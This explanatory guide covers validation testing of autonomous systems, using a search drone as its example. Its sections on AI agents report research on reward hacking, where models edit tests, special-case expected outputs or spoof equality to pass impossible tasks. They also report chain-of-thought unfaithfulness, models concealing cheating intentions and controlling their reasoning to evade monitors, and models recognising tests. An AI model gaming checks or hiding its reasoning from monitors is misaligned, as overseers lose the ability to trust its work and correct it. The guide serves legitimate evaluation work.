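| Scores for possible headings | Highest where a track is in view | Highest where ground is unsearched | Yes, if the software stores them |

The images show that both drones recognise a marker when one is in view, but someone checking the reports could easily mistake them for proof of a proper search.

The dead ends are the best evidence in the table. If the crew drove 300 metres to close a gate and planted nothing on the way, a drone searching for markers has little reason to fly along that stretch. A drone that flies along it on every sortie is almost certainly responding to the track. The other rows leave some doubt, because markers and tracks lie together and a drone that searches well ends up near both. The testers would have to change the field to settle which one the drone is responding to.

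### Written reasoning as evidence

AI agents built on language models usually write out intermediate steps before they act. This text, the *chain of thought*, is a readable process observable that can show things a list of commands doesn't. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra often acknowledged the scope of its task in its reasoning before exceeding that scope, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. From the commands alone, a tester might have concluded that the model had misunderstood its instructions.

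The text may also omit what decided the answer. In April 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often invented justifications for these answers, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

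A mention is therefore much better evidence than silence. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have used a hint or not, and that models never mention hints they haven't used. Silence then lowers the probability that the model used the hint from 50% to 43% if the model mentions 25% of the hints it uses, and to 9% if it mentions 90%.

Models differ widely in how often their reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed their answer. Young asked 12 models 498 questions, each once without a hint and once with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and the share of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure for the same model, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge used a looser definition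 of acknowledgement.

The measured rate of acknowledgement depends a good deal on the judge. One AI judge found acknowledgements in 69.7% of all cases, while a mixture of keyword rules and other AI judges found them in 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Young also ran a keyword search, which found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Testers who save only the answers therefore lose most of this evidence.

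A switch to the hinted answer doesn't prove that the hint caused it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that the model might have given the same answer anyway. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, use a score that allows for this when the hint is the correct answer. Let p₁ be the share of correct answers with the hint and p₀ the share without it. At least

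R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers with the hint are then due to it. If p₁ is 80% and p₀ is 40%, R is one half. A monitor that reads the reasoning and detects the hint's influence in 30% of those answers scores 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and the maximum is 1. The score counts how often the monitor raises a flag, without checking that it flags the right answers, so one that flagged half of them at random would score a perfect 1.

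A model that doesn't mention a hint isn't always concealing it. Exame describes work by Zaman and Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed a test for mentioning the hint counted as faithful on other measures. Testers can also look for contradictions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and defend it with different arguments. If a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question is reversed, at least one of its explanations is wrong.

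Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to leave the intention out and often cheated anyway. If a model has been trained this way, reasoning that shows no intention to cheat is weak evidence that the model didn't cheat, so testers should ask the developer whether the reasoning was ever a target of training. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call such reasoning a promising but possibly fragile source of evidence, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

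### Declining monitorability

*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can detect what a model is doing, here from its reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Six months later, OpenAI stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its reasoning text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Financial Express reports that, for reasoning of moderate length, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%.

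OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in unrelated text. But some successful simulated attacks contained only commands and no written reasoning, so testers can examine only the action log for those runs.

Models' reasoning may continue to become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that this will happen as models grow more capable, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Fortune (2026) reports that several experts worry about Astra's "looped" design, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly. They fear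 that other companies will copy and extend the technique until a model's reasoning is completely opaque, though they don't necessarily think it makes Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Wang and colleagues found that more loops reduced monitorability on some tasks, but they did not find that looped models were generally harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size. They could test only small open models, so their results provide little evidence about Astra.

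Giving a monitor more text can make it less accurate. Exame reports an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed runs where GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has published the number of runs or an explanation, and AISI warns that models from one family may share blind spots. In other studies, the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone didn't reveal. A sensible precaution is to have one reviewer judge the actions before anyone reads the reasoning, and to keep both verdicts.

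### What interpretability can add

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes between input and output. One tool interpretability researchers use to try to work out what these numbers represent is a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict some fact from them. Young mentions using probes to look for information about whether an answer is correct, since the written reasoning may not include it.

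The weather service could train a probe to predict, from the activations of the drone's network, whether a tyre track is in view. If the probe succeeds, the network represents tracks in some form, but a network that searches properly might represent them too, just as it represents hedges. To find out whether the drone uses this information, researchers would have to alter those activations while replaying a recorded flight and see whether the chosen heading changes. Sparrow and colleagues note that techniques for explaining a trained network require detailed access to its structure and weights, which a manufacturer may refuse to give.

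Interpretability is currently more useful for suggesting what to test than for deciding whether a run passed. OpenAI says the Astra results reinforce the need for auditing methods beyond written reasoning, but according to Financial Express, the company is still investigating activation monitoring.

### Runtime assurance

Some of these observables are also useful while the system is in service. In *runtime assurance*, a separate program monitors the system as it operates and responds if something goes wrong. The response can range from an alert to a recovery manoeuvre or a safe shutdown. The Department of Defense describes this program as a deterministic "wrapper", which means it always responds to the same readings in the same way. Its developers don't need to know how the learned software works, and the team can use it to try riskier situations during tests.

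The department considers the safety boundary hard to define. Suppose the wrapper must stop the drone before it crosses the fence. At 12 metres per second, the drone can fly 12 metres between readings. It needs another 18 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and the logger may be wrong by 3 metres. The wrapper must therefore intervene 33 metres from the fence, so the drone can't use about 13% of a square kilometre. If the drone slows to 4 metres per second near the fence, a 9-metre margin is enough and the unusable area falls to under 4%.

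Testers should log every intervention by the wrapper. A sortie that would have failed without the wrapper is evidence about the drone and wrapper together. The service can count it as a success only if the same wrapper will fly on real missions. The wrapper also needs its own tests, and it uses computing power that the drone may need for searching.

Developers of AI agents use similar monitors. AISI says that one AI model typically reviews an agent's actions and reasoning so that it can stop the agent before harm occurs. OpenAI says it monitors all tool use in Astra's external deployment for misaligned behaviour. These monitors are learned systems, so unlike a deterministic wrapper, they can have the blind spots that AISI found.

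A wrapper may also check for anomalies, or departures from expected behaviour. If the weather service defines expected behaviour from the test flights, following tyre tracks will count as normal. Over open country without tracks, the drone's flight might look abnormal within minutes, and the wrapper could bring it back safely. The packages would still be in the field, so the service should record a failed mission even though the fallback worked.

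## Searching for unexpected methods before acceptance

An engineer discovered the drone's reliance on tyre tracks by chance, after a string of successful sorties. Testers can also search deliberately for unexpected methods before the buyer accepts the system. The easiest way is to set a task that the system can't complete by the intended method and see whether it passes. Changing one feature of the test area takes a few more runs, and an automatic search through thousands of conditions needs a simulator.

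### Control runs

In a *control run*, the testers make it impossible to pass by the intended method. If the system passes anyway, either the test is faulty or the system used another method.

The weather service could remove all ten markers, leave the field otherwise unchanged and score the next sortie against the old survey, as if they were still there. A drone that looks for markers will find none and fail, but one that has memorised the hiding places may report nine "correct" positions and pass. The service could also leave the drone on the ground and give the scoring program an empty report, which the program will pass only if it has a bug.

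*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) applied the same idea to AI agents that write code. It took 103 problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and 349 from SWE-bench Verified, and changed the tests to contradict the written description. In a *one-off* task, a single expected answer is wrong. For example, the changed test expects 3 from a function that should return 2. In a *conflicting* task, the tests require two different answers to the same question. The model's instructions are to follow the description, so a model that passes the tests has disobeyed its instructions.

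A language model wrote the changed tests, and some were faulty. Zhong and colleagues ran the changed SWE-bench tests on the known correct repair and on the unrepaired code, both of which should fail. They removed the tests that either version passed, which were 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) leaves out another 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because their changed test files were still broken, for example because they didn't compile. A model can rarely cheat its way past a test that can't run, so keeping these tasks would probably have made models look more honest than they were.

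GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted the test's calls and returned a different answer on the second. GPT-5 once created a value that counted as equal to any text the test compared it with.

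Models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because even cheating on a hard task requires understanding it, which takes a lot of work. Testers who do control runs only on their hardest tasks could therefore miss most of the cheating.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) repeated the LiveCodeBench part with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. All of these passes came from one-off tasks, where Sonnet's rate was 43%. The models cheated only by writing special cases into their code, and a single special case can't satisfy two contradictory tests. A tester who had used only conflicting tasks would have found no cheating by any of the three models.

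The wording of the instructions made a large difference in both studies:

| Change to the instructions | Tasks | Model | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and report any faulty test | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stop and report any faulty test | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Option to hand the task to a person | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
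| Option to hand the task to a person | Conflicting SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| "This session is recorded." | One-off LiveCodeBench | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 10% |
| Do not special-case tests | One-off LiveCodeBench | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 2% |

These effects don't carry over reliably to other tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%, and in METR's earlier experiment, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. Control runs should therefore use the instructions the system will have in service. If the test instructions mention a recording and the real ones don't, the test will probably underestimate cheating.

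Ghosh also asked the models for a final report after each task. In all 55 cases of cheating, the models disclosed the special case in that report. Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of 52 cases before Ghosh asked. Asking a language model what it did takes almost no effort, so testers should do it after every control run, though a model that has learned to hide its cheating might not disclose it as readily.

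Other agents' work can also change the result. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that contained a faulty test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced the increase to a line in the team's instructions that promised acceptance for any code that passed the tests the agents could see. Once agents had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw such a cheat. For most of the other models, a control run with a single agent would poorly predict how they behave in a team.

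A high pass rate on impossible tasks doesn't mean that the same share of ordinary passes is false, because a system may work honestly whenever it can. Testers also need the opposite control, a run that should pass. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 639 tasks for software agents, using a reference solution and an empty one. For 125 of the tasks, no agent passed honestly. Reviewers of tasks proposed for the benchmark rejected many that agents had failed, citing ambiguous wording or a faulty checking program. A drone sortie flown by a skilled searcher should pass, and if it doesn't, the testers should examine the field and the scoring before blaming the drone.

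### Removing cues and planting false ones

A drone that follows tyre tracks will fail the control run in the empty field because it reports only the markers it sees. A drone that ignores the tracks will fail for the same reason, so the route is more informative than the result. With no markers to hover over, a drone that ignores the tracks should spend only about 4% of its flight within 5 metres of a track, since that ground makes up 4% of the area. If it spends 60% of its flight there, it is following the tracks.

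The crew can then put the markers back and rake out the tracks. If the drone finds only two markers, it may have needed the tracks, or the raked soil may have confused its recognition software. To separate these explanations, the crew can fly another sortie with the tracks intact and similar strips raked elsewhere, including around the markers, much as medical researchers use sham operations. If the drone finds its usual nine or ten, raked soil isn't the problem.

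For the decoy test, an aircraft drops the markers and the crew drives around the field without going near any of them, so the tracks now lead away from what the drone should find.

| Field | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks raked out, markers in place | Finds about as many as before | It can search without tracks, though it may still use them when they are there |
| Tracks raked out, markers in place | Wanders and finds few | It relied on tracks and never learned to search |
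| Tracks raked out, markers in place | Flies along the raked strips | The raking left a new cue, so the test needs repeating with dropped markers |
| Decoy tracks, markers elsewhere | Ignores the tracks and finds most markers | It doesn't depend on tracks |
| Decoy tracks, markers elsewhere | Follows the tracks first, then finds most markers | It prefers tracks but has another way to search |
| Decoy tracks, markers elsewhere | Follows the tracks to the end and back, and finds few | It has learned to follow tracks as a goal |
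| Tracks but no markers | Covers the field and reports nothing | It is probably searching properly |
| Tracks but no markers | Stays near the tracks and reports nothing | It follows tracks but reports only what it sees |
| Tracks but no markers | Reports the old hiding places | It has memorised them |

The service should write such a table before anyone flies. After a disappointing sortie, it is easy to decide that the light was bad.

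A drone that fails in the decoy field might still pass in the raked one, so neither field can replace the other. All three tests in the table also depend on someone having suspected that the drone was using the tracks. If it relies instead on the shine of fresh paint on the markers, it will pass all three.

### Holding back part of the scoring

Testers can also catch some shortcuts without suspecting a particular one by keeping part of the scoring secret. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original problems, because programmers normally use tests to find their mistakes. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original problems, though the models could still write special cases to pass the tests.

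Another option is to show the system some tests and score it on others. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, scores an agent's work during the run but keeps the scoring program, a held-out set of tests and the reference solution private. But Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that held-out tests improved the detection of cheating only minimally, while a language model that judged the code was highly effective in clear cases.

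Keeping part of a test secret helps only if that part differs from the rest in a way that defeats the shortcut. If the weather service keeps a second field secret until the acceptance trials, but the crew drives to the markers there too, the drone will still pass the test. The second field also becomes much less useful after one use, because the developers learn from the result and may train the drone on similar ground.

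### Moving to another simulator or to the field

A method that exploits an error in one simulator should stop working in another that doesn't share the error. Engineers rely heavily on simulators for driverless cars because, as *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) explains, time, resources and law severely limit physical tests. Comparing results from two simulators is therefore often the first check that takes the least time and resources.

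*FaultGene* (2026) describes tests on a rig that connects real driving hardware to a simulated road. The researchers dropped some of the camera's images and compared the effects with those found using an earlier test method, ADDT. In both, following another vehicle was the most robust task, overtaking the most sensitive, and turning through a large curve in between, but the absolute success rates differed. The shared ranking can help testers choose which conditions to try on a real road, but they can't use it to show that a car meets a 90% threshold.

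Testing the drone in a simulator might reveal by accident that it relies on the tracks. Whoever built the simulated field probably left them out, so the drone would search badly there. The team would be tempted to blame the graphics, and could be right. Flying the drone over a real field without tracks would show whether the graphics or the missing tracks caused the problem.

### Falsification

Once they have a simulator, testers can let a program look for trouble. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes three goals for such a program, which controls the disturbances that the system meets. It can look for any sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure, look for the likeliest such sequence, or estimate how probable failure is overall. The first goal is *falsification*. It needs no knowledge of the system's code, and works as follows:

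1. The testers choose a criterion with a margin, such as the drone's distance inside the boundary.
2. They list what the program may vary and by how much, for instance wind of up to 12 metres per second and position errors of up to 3 metres.
3. The program picks a set of values, runs the simulation and records the smallest margin.
4. It tries new values, mostly close to those that gave the smallest margins so far.
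5. It stops when a margin falls below zero or it has used up its allotted runs.

Suppose the first 50 simulated sorties all stay inside the fence, and the closest approach is 11 metres, in a strong west wind. The program varies that sortie and finds that a gust during a turn brings the drone within 6 metres of the fence. It then adds a position error in the same direction, and the drone crosses the fence by 2 metres. If the program had recorded only whether each sortie passed, it would have had no basis for choosing the windy one to vary.

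Programs differ mainly in how they choose the next values. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists several methods, including genetic algorithms, which keep and recombine the most promising sets of values, and surrogate models, which quickly approximate the results of the full simulation.

The second step determines whether the search can find an unexpected method. A program that can vary only wind and position errors will never find that the drone depends on tracks. If it can also move the tracks, and the criterion is the number of markers found, it should find a failure quickly, because the score will drop sharply whenever the tracks lead away from the markers. Testers should therefore let the program vary things that ought not to matter, such as tracks, shadows and the colour of the grass. The Department of Defense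 describes a simpler version, *automatic domain randomization*, in which a program generates many random combinations of weather, terrain, lighting and sensor noise. The Department warns that an expert has to set realistic ranges for these conditions.

### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification can return a failure that would almost never happen, such as one on a sortie with three severe gusts in a row. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure instead. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains how this method uses reinforcement learning, the same kind of training that produced the drone. A second learning program acts as an adversary and chooses a disturbance at each step. The simulator then computes what happens next and reports whether the system has failed. The adversary earns more reward for more likely failures.

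To compare failures, the testers need a model of how often each disturbance occurs. Suppose that in any minute the air has a 90% chance of being calm, a 9% chance of a moderate gust and a 1% chance of a severe one, independently of the other minutes. Consider three sequences that each push the drone over the fence within three minutes:

| Sequence | Probability |
|---|---|
| Three severe gusts | 0.01³ = 0.000001 |
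| Three moderate gusts | 0.09³ = 0.000729 |
| Two calm minutes, then a severe gust | 0.9² × 0.01 = 0.0081 |

Falsification may stop at any of these failing sequences. Adaptive stress testing looks for the last one, which is about 11 times as likely as three moderate gusts. The adversary can receive a reward equal to the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, plus a penalty at the end if the drone hasn't failed. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failing sequence with the highest total reward is also the most likely.

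The most likely failure sequence is only part of the risk. If a severe gust in the first or second minute, with the other two minutes calm, would also push the drone over the fence, each of those sequences adds another 0.0081 to the probability of failure. Estimating the total is a separate task, which *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers alongside falsification.

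Aircraft were an early application. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment* describes how Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on a prototype system for avoiding mid-air collisions, to find the most likely flight paths that ended in a collision. A talk at JuliaCon (2025), a programming conference, applied algorithms from the textbook to a similar case. Two simulated aircraft are on a collision course, and a series of observation errors misleads the controller that should keep them apart. Testing each error on its own could easily miss such a failure, because it results from the sequence of errors.

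Testers still have to work out what the failures have in common. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, a thesis, points out that methods of this kind supply examples of failures but no general description of them. It proposes a program that writes the description as a formula in signal temporal logic. For the drone, an engineer might learn that it crosses the fence whenever the wind exceeds 8 metres per second at some point during a turn, which is more useful than having 200 separate flight logs.

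### Adversaries, outliers and failure paths

The Department of Defense recommends three other kinds of search. One is *adversarial testing*, which uses simulated enemies or hostile AI to probe for weaknesses. The weather service could ask a colleague to play the enemy and design a field where a drone would pass without searching, and the colleague might well think of tracks. The department warns that testers' assumptions about an adversary may not match real threats, and that repeated hostile trials wear out equipment.

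*Automated outlier search* looks for runs that differ sharply from the rest. Suppose the drone covers 30% of the field on average, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, and one sortie covers 52%, about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. The testers check the weather and find that heavy rain had washed out the tracks the night before, so the drone had nothing to follow and wandered. The search would not have flagged the other sorties, because following tracks was normal for this drone. Testers should therefore also compare it with a drone whose method they know.

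A related tool, *boundary search*, looks for conditions where performance changes rapidly. If the drone finds about nine markers at every light level down to a certain point, but only five when it is slightly darker, that light level is a good one to test with expensive field sorties. The department notes that both tools depend on sufficiently representative models.

*Failure path testing* subjects the system to invalid inputs, lost connections or too little memory, and checks that it recovers or fails safely. For the drone, the most informative fault may be a dead camera, which testers can reproduce in a simulator by replacing the camera's images with grey squares. The grey squares contain no markers, so the test also serves as a control run. If the drone still reports markers, it is getting their positions from somewhere other than its camera.

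People can also search without running the system. In *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), experts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system, then ask how each control action could cause harm if it came too early or too late, lasted too long or didn't happen. In a case that the department cites, Bowers and Thomas (2023) describe a team that used STPA on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but had not yet made its test flight. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. One issue was that the handover between the software and the human pilot was sometimes ambiguous.

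These numbers show that the official reviews had missed many issues, but not how many of those issues would have caused trouble in flight. The department also warns that the quality of such an analysis varies widely with the experts who do it.

### False passes and simulator errors

A search can find only the kinds of failure that its criterion measures. A program that searches for flights that bring the drone close to the fence won't flag a flight in which the drone circles a flock of sheep for four minutes. False passes are even harder to find, because their margins are positive and the search counts them as successes. To find them, testers have to search for sorties that pass while a process observable looks wrong, such as those with nine correct reports and more than half the flight near a track. They can also search for passes that cover as little ground as possible, which depends less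 on suspecting a particular cue.

Errors in the simulator can look like faults in the system. A search program optimises a score, and it will exploit anything that improves that score, including simulator errors. Zhong and colleagues recount a 1998 case in which an evolutionary program found a way to land a simulated aircraft with a perfect score. It created a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. A search for failures could just as easily find a gust that the simulator handles wrongly and report a drone crash.

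Before the developers change anything, the testers should replay the failure in a second simulator and then, if it is safe, in the field. For a boundary failure, they can give the drone a map with the boundary 50 metres inside the real fence, so it can cross the mapped boundary without flying over the neighbour's land. If the failure occurs only in the first simulator, that simulator probably caused it, although the second one may be too crude to reproduce it.

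### Systems that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Like AISI's simulation, it can make test results look better or worse than the model's behaviour in service. Sonnet 5.5 cheated much less after a single sentence about recording, so signs of observation can change a model's behaviour.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. Their score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real work, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and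 Google, the newest from each company scored highest, so models released since probably do at least as well.

Part of the score may reflect writing style. In a separate experiment on real-use records, every model rated the records that Claude Opus 4.5 helped produce as the least test-like. Which model appeared in the record accounted for 11.25% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues partly correct for this by adjusting the scores or using records from the same family of models.

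The models were also explicitly asked, so Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They did not measure whether models act on what they notice, but they cite separate experiments suggesting that some do. When researchers altered the activations linked to evaluation awareness, the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed.

A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognised the test. Only 1 of 570 transcripts in Ghosh's standard runs contained a remark that the task looked like a test, but the transcripts left out the models' private reasoning. Li and colleagues report that models without a reasoning step mention a test less than 1% of the time, and that this doesn't show they are unaware of it. Testers of language models can use EvalDetectBench to measure how recognisable their test is, and make it more realistic if the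 score is high.

The drone can behave differently in a test, even though it has no concept of one, because a test field contains things that open country lacks. The weather service can check for these differences by training a small image classifier to tell photographs of the test field from photographs of real landing sites. If the classifier does little better than guessing, there are probably few differences for the drone to exploit. If it is nearly always right, the testers can find out which parts of the pictures it relies on, and may discover the tyre tracks before the drone flies.

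## How many runs show that a threshold is met

If 18 of the drone's 20 test sorties succeed, its pass rate is 90%, exactly the weather service's threshold, but this is weak evidence that the drone succeeds 90% of the time. A drone with a true success rate of only 80% would do at least as well in about 21% of such tests, and one with a rate of 75% in about 9%. More sorties narrow the range of plausible true rates only slowly. After 90 successes in 100 sorties, the service still couldn't confidently rule out a true rate of 86%.

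To show a success rate of at least 90%, the drone therefore has to exceed 90% in the test by a margin that depends on the number of sorties.

### The binomial test plan

A test plan fixes two numbers before the first sortie: the number of sorties, *n*, and the number of failures it allows, *c*. Suppose each sortie fails with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of at most *c* failures is

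P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *q*ᵏ (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from 0 to *c*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* sorties out of *n*. For 90% confidence, the testers make *n* large enough that P is at most 10% when *q* is 0.1. If they allow no failures, P is simply 0.9ⁿ. This is about 10.9% for 21 sorties and 9.8% for 22, so the drone has to complete 22 sorties without a failure. If the testers allow one failure, they need 38 sorties, and if they allow two, they need 52.

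The plan's 90% confidence means that a drone below the threshold has at most a 10% chance of passing, not that a drone that passed has a 90% chance of meeting the threshold. Suppose a tenth of the drones on the market succeed in 95% of sorties and the rest in 85%. About 32% of the better drones and 3% of the others would pass the 22-sortie plan. Because the others are nine times as numerous, only about 56% of the drones that passed would meet the threshold.

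The calculation also assumes that the sorties are independent. Flying 22 sorties over the same ten markers on one calm morning is closer to repeating a single test. If the sorties formed 11 pairs that always succeeded or failed together, 22 clean sorties would provide only as much evidence as 11 independent ones, and the confidence would fall from 90% to 69%. The crew should move the markers between sorties and spread the sorties over different days.

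### Risks to the buyer and the maker

DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, distinguishes two risks. *Consumer risk* is the chance that a system below the threshold passes, and *producer risk* is the chance that a system above it fails. An *operating characteristic curve* shows both by plotting the chance of passing against the true success rate. The table gives a few points on the curves for four test plans, each with 90% confidence.

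| Sorties | Failures allowed | Passes if the true rate is 90% | Passes if it is 95% | Passes if it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 10% | 32% | 80% |
| 38 | 1 | 10% | 43% | 94% |
| 52 | 2 | 10% | 51% | 98% |
| 175 | 12 | 10% | 90% | Over 99% |

All four plans protect the buyer equally well at the threshold, but they differ in how often they would reject a maker's good drone. A drone that succeeds 95% of the time is clearly good enough, yet it would fail the 22-sortie plan about two times in three. To give it a 90% chance of passing, the service would have to fly 175 sorties, which would take 44 days at four sorties a day.

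DOT&E sets no default level for either risk and wants each programme to justify its own. If the service rejects a good drone, it keeps its present ground crew, who find 70% of the packages, and pays for another round of development. A buyer may still be tempted by the 22-sortie plan because it is short and looks strict.

Testers can check some requirements more efficiently by measuring time instead of counting passes. In an example from DOT&E, a howitzer must have a 75% chance of completing an 18-hour mission without a failure. If failures occur at a constant rate, this requirement is equivalent to a mean time between failures of 62.5 hours, because e^(−18/62.5) is about 0.75. Every hour of operation then counts as evidence, including the hours of a mission that ended in a failure.

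A short time-based test can still be unfair to the maker. STAT T&E COE (2013), an American defence centre for test statistics, criticises the "three times rule", which runs a system for three times its required mean time between failures and allows one failure. A system that only just meets the requirement passes about 20% of the time, so a pass gives about 80% confidence that the requirement is met. But a system with twice the required mean time between failures still fails the test about 44% of the time.

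Testers can also save sorties by deciding after each one whether to accept the system, reject it or continue. According to SaRS, the British Safety and Reliability Society, such a *sequential test* can take longer than a fixed one but is shorter on average if the system is good. Its limits have to allow for the repeated decisions. Suppose the service plans 22 sorties and accepts the drone if none fails, but otherwise extends the test to 38 sorties, allowing one failure, and then to 52, allowing two. A drone with a true success rate of exactly 90% then has a 17% chance of passing, although each plan on its own would give it about 10%.

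### Accidents too rare to count

Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a vehicle have fewer than one accident per million hours when it drives in daylight on major highways. If accidents happen at a constant rate of one per million hours, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−*T*/1,000,000). This falls to 5% when *T* is about 3 million, so it takes about 3 million hours without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the vehicle meets the limit. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving ten daylight hours a day, would need more than eight years. A single accident would raise the required total to about 4.7 million hours.

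Leahy and colleagues point out that collecting this much data on real roads would mean putting unverified cars into service for years. Engineers of conventional systems instead work out how reliable the sensors, actuators and control system must be for the whole vehicle to meet its limit, and then verify those parts. Leahy and colleagues expect this approach to need new methods for autonomous systems.

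Suppose a car encounters a stationary obstacle once every 1,000 hours and crashes whenever it fails to stop. To keep these crashes below one per million hours, it may fail to stop in at most one encounter in 1,000. Testers can stage such encounters on a track, and about 3,000 in a row without a failure would show this with 95% confidence. If the car has two independent detectors and either can make it stop, each may miss about one obstacle in 32. Showing that takes only 95 encounters per detector without a miss.

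The smaller number depends heavily on the detectors being independent. If low sun blinds both in one encounter in 100, the car fails at least ten times as often as the limit allows, however well each detector did in its own test. Accidents with stationary obstacles also can't use up the whole limit, because cars have other kinds of accident. Leahy and colleagues therefore call for research into checking that the detailed requirements are correct and complete.

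### When one score covers several methods

The binomial plan treats every success alike. Suppose that the drone sometimes searches the ground and sometimes follows tyre tracks. Searching succeeds in 99% of sorties anywhere, while following tracks succeeds in 99% on the test range but in only 30% in the field. If a share *s* of sorties follow tracks, the success rate in the field is

0.99 × (1 − *s*) + 0.30 × *s*.

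| Share of sorties that follow tracks | Success on the range | Success in the field |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | 99% | 92.1% |
| 13% | 99% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 99% | 64.5% |

Each of these drones would have about an 80% chance of passing the 22-sortie plan. Flying more sorties on the same range would only make the service more certain of the 99% success rate.

The testers should therefore use the flight logs to classify each sortie by method, and report the results for each method separately. Suppose that 6 of 60 sorties followed tracks and all 60 succeeded. With 90% confidence, the success rate on the range is at least 96% for the method used in the other 54 sorties, but the lower bound for following tracks is only 68%. To learn how well following tracks works in the field, the crew has to fly sorties where the tracks don't lead to the markers.

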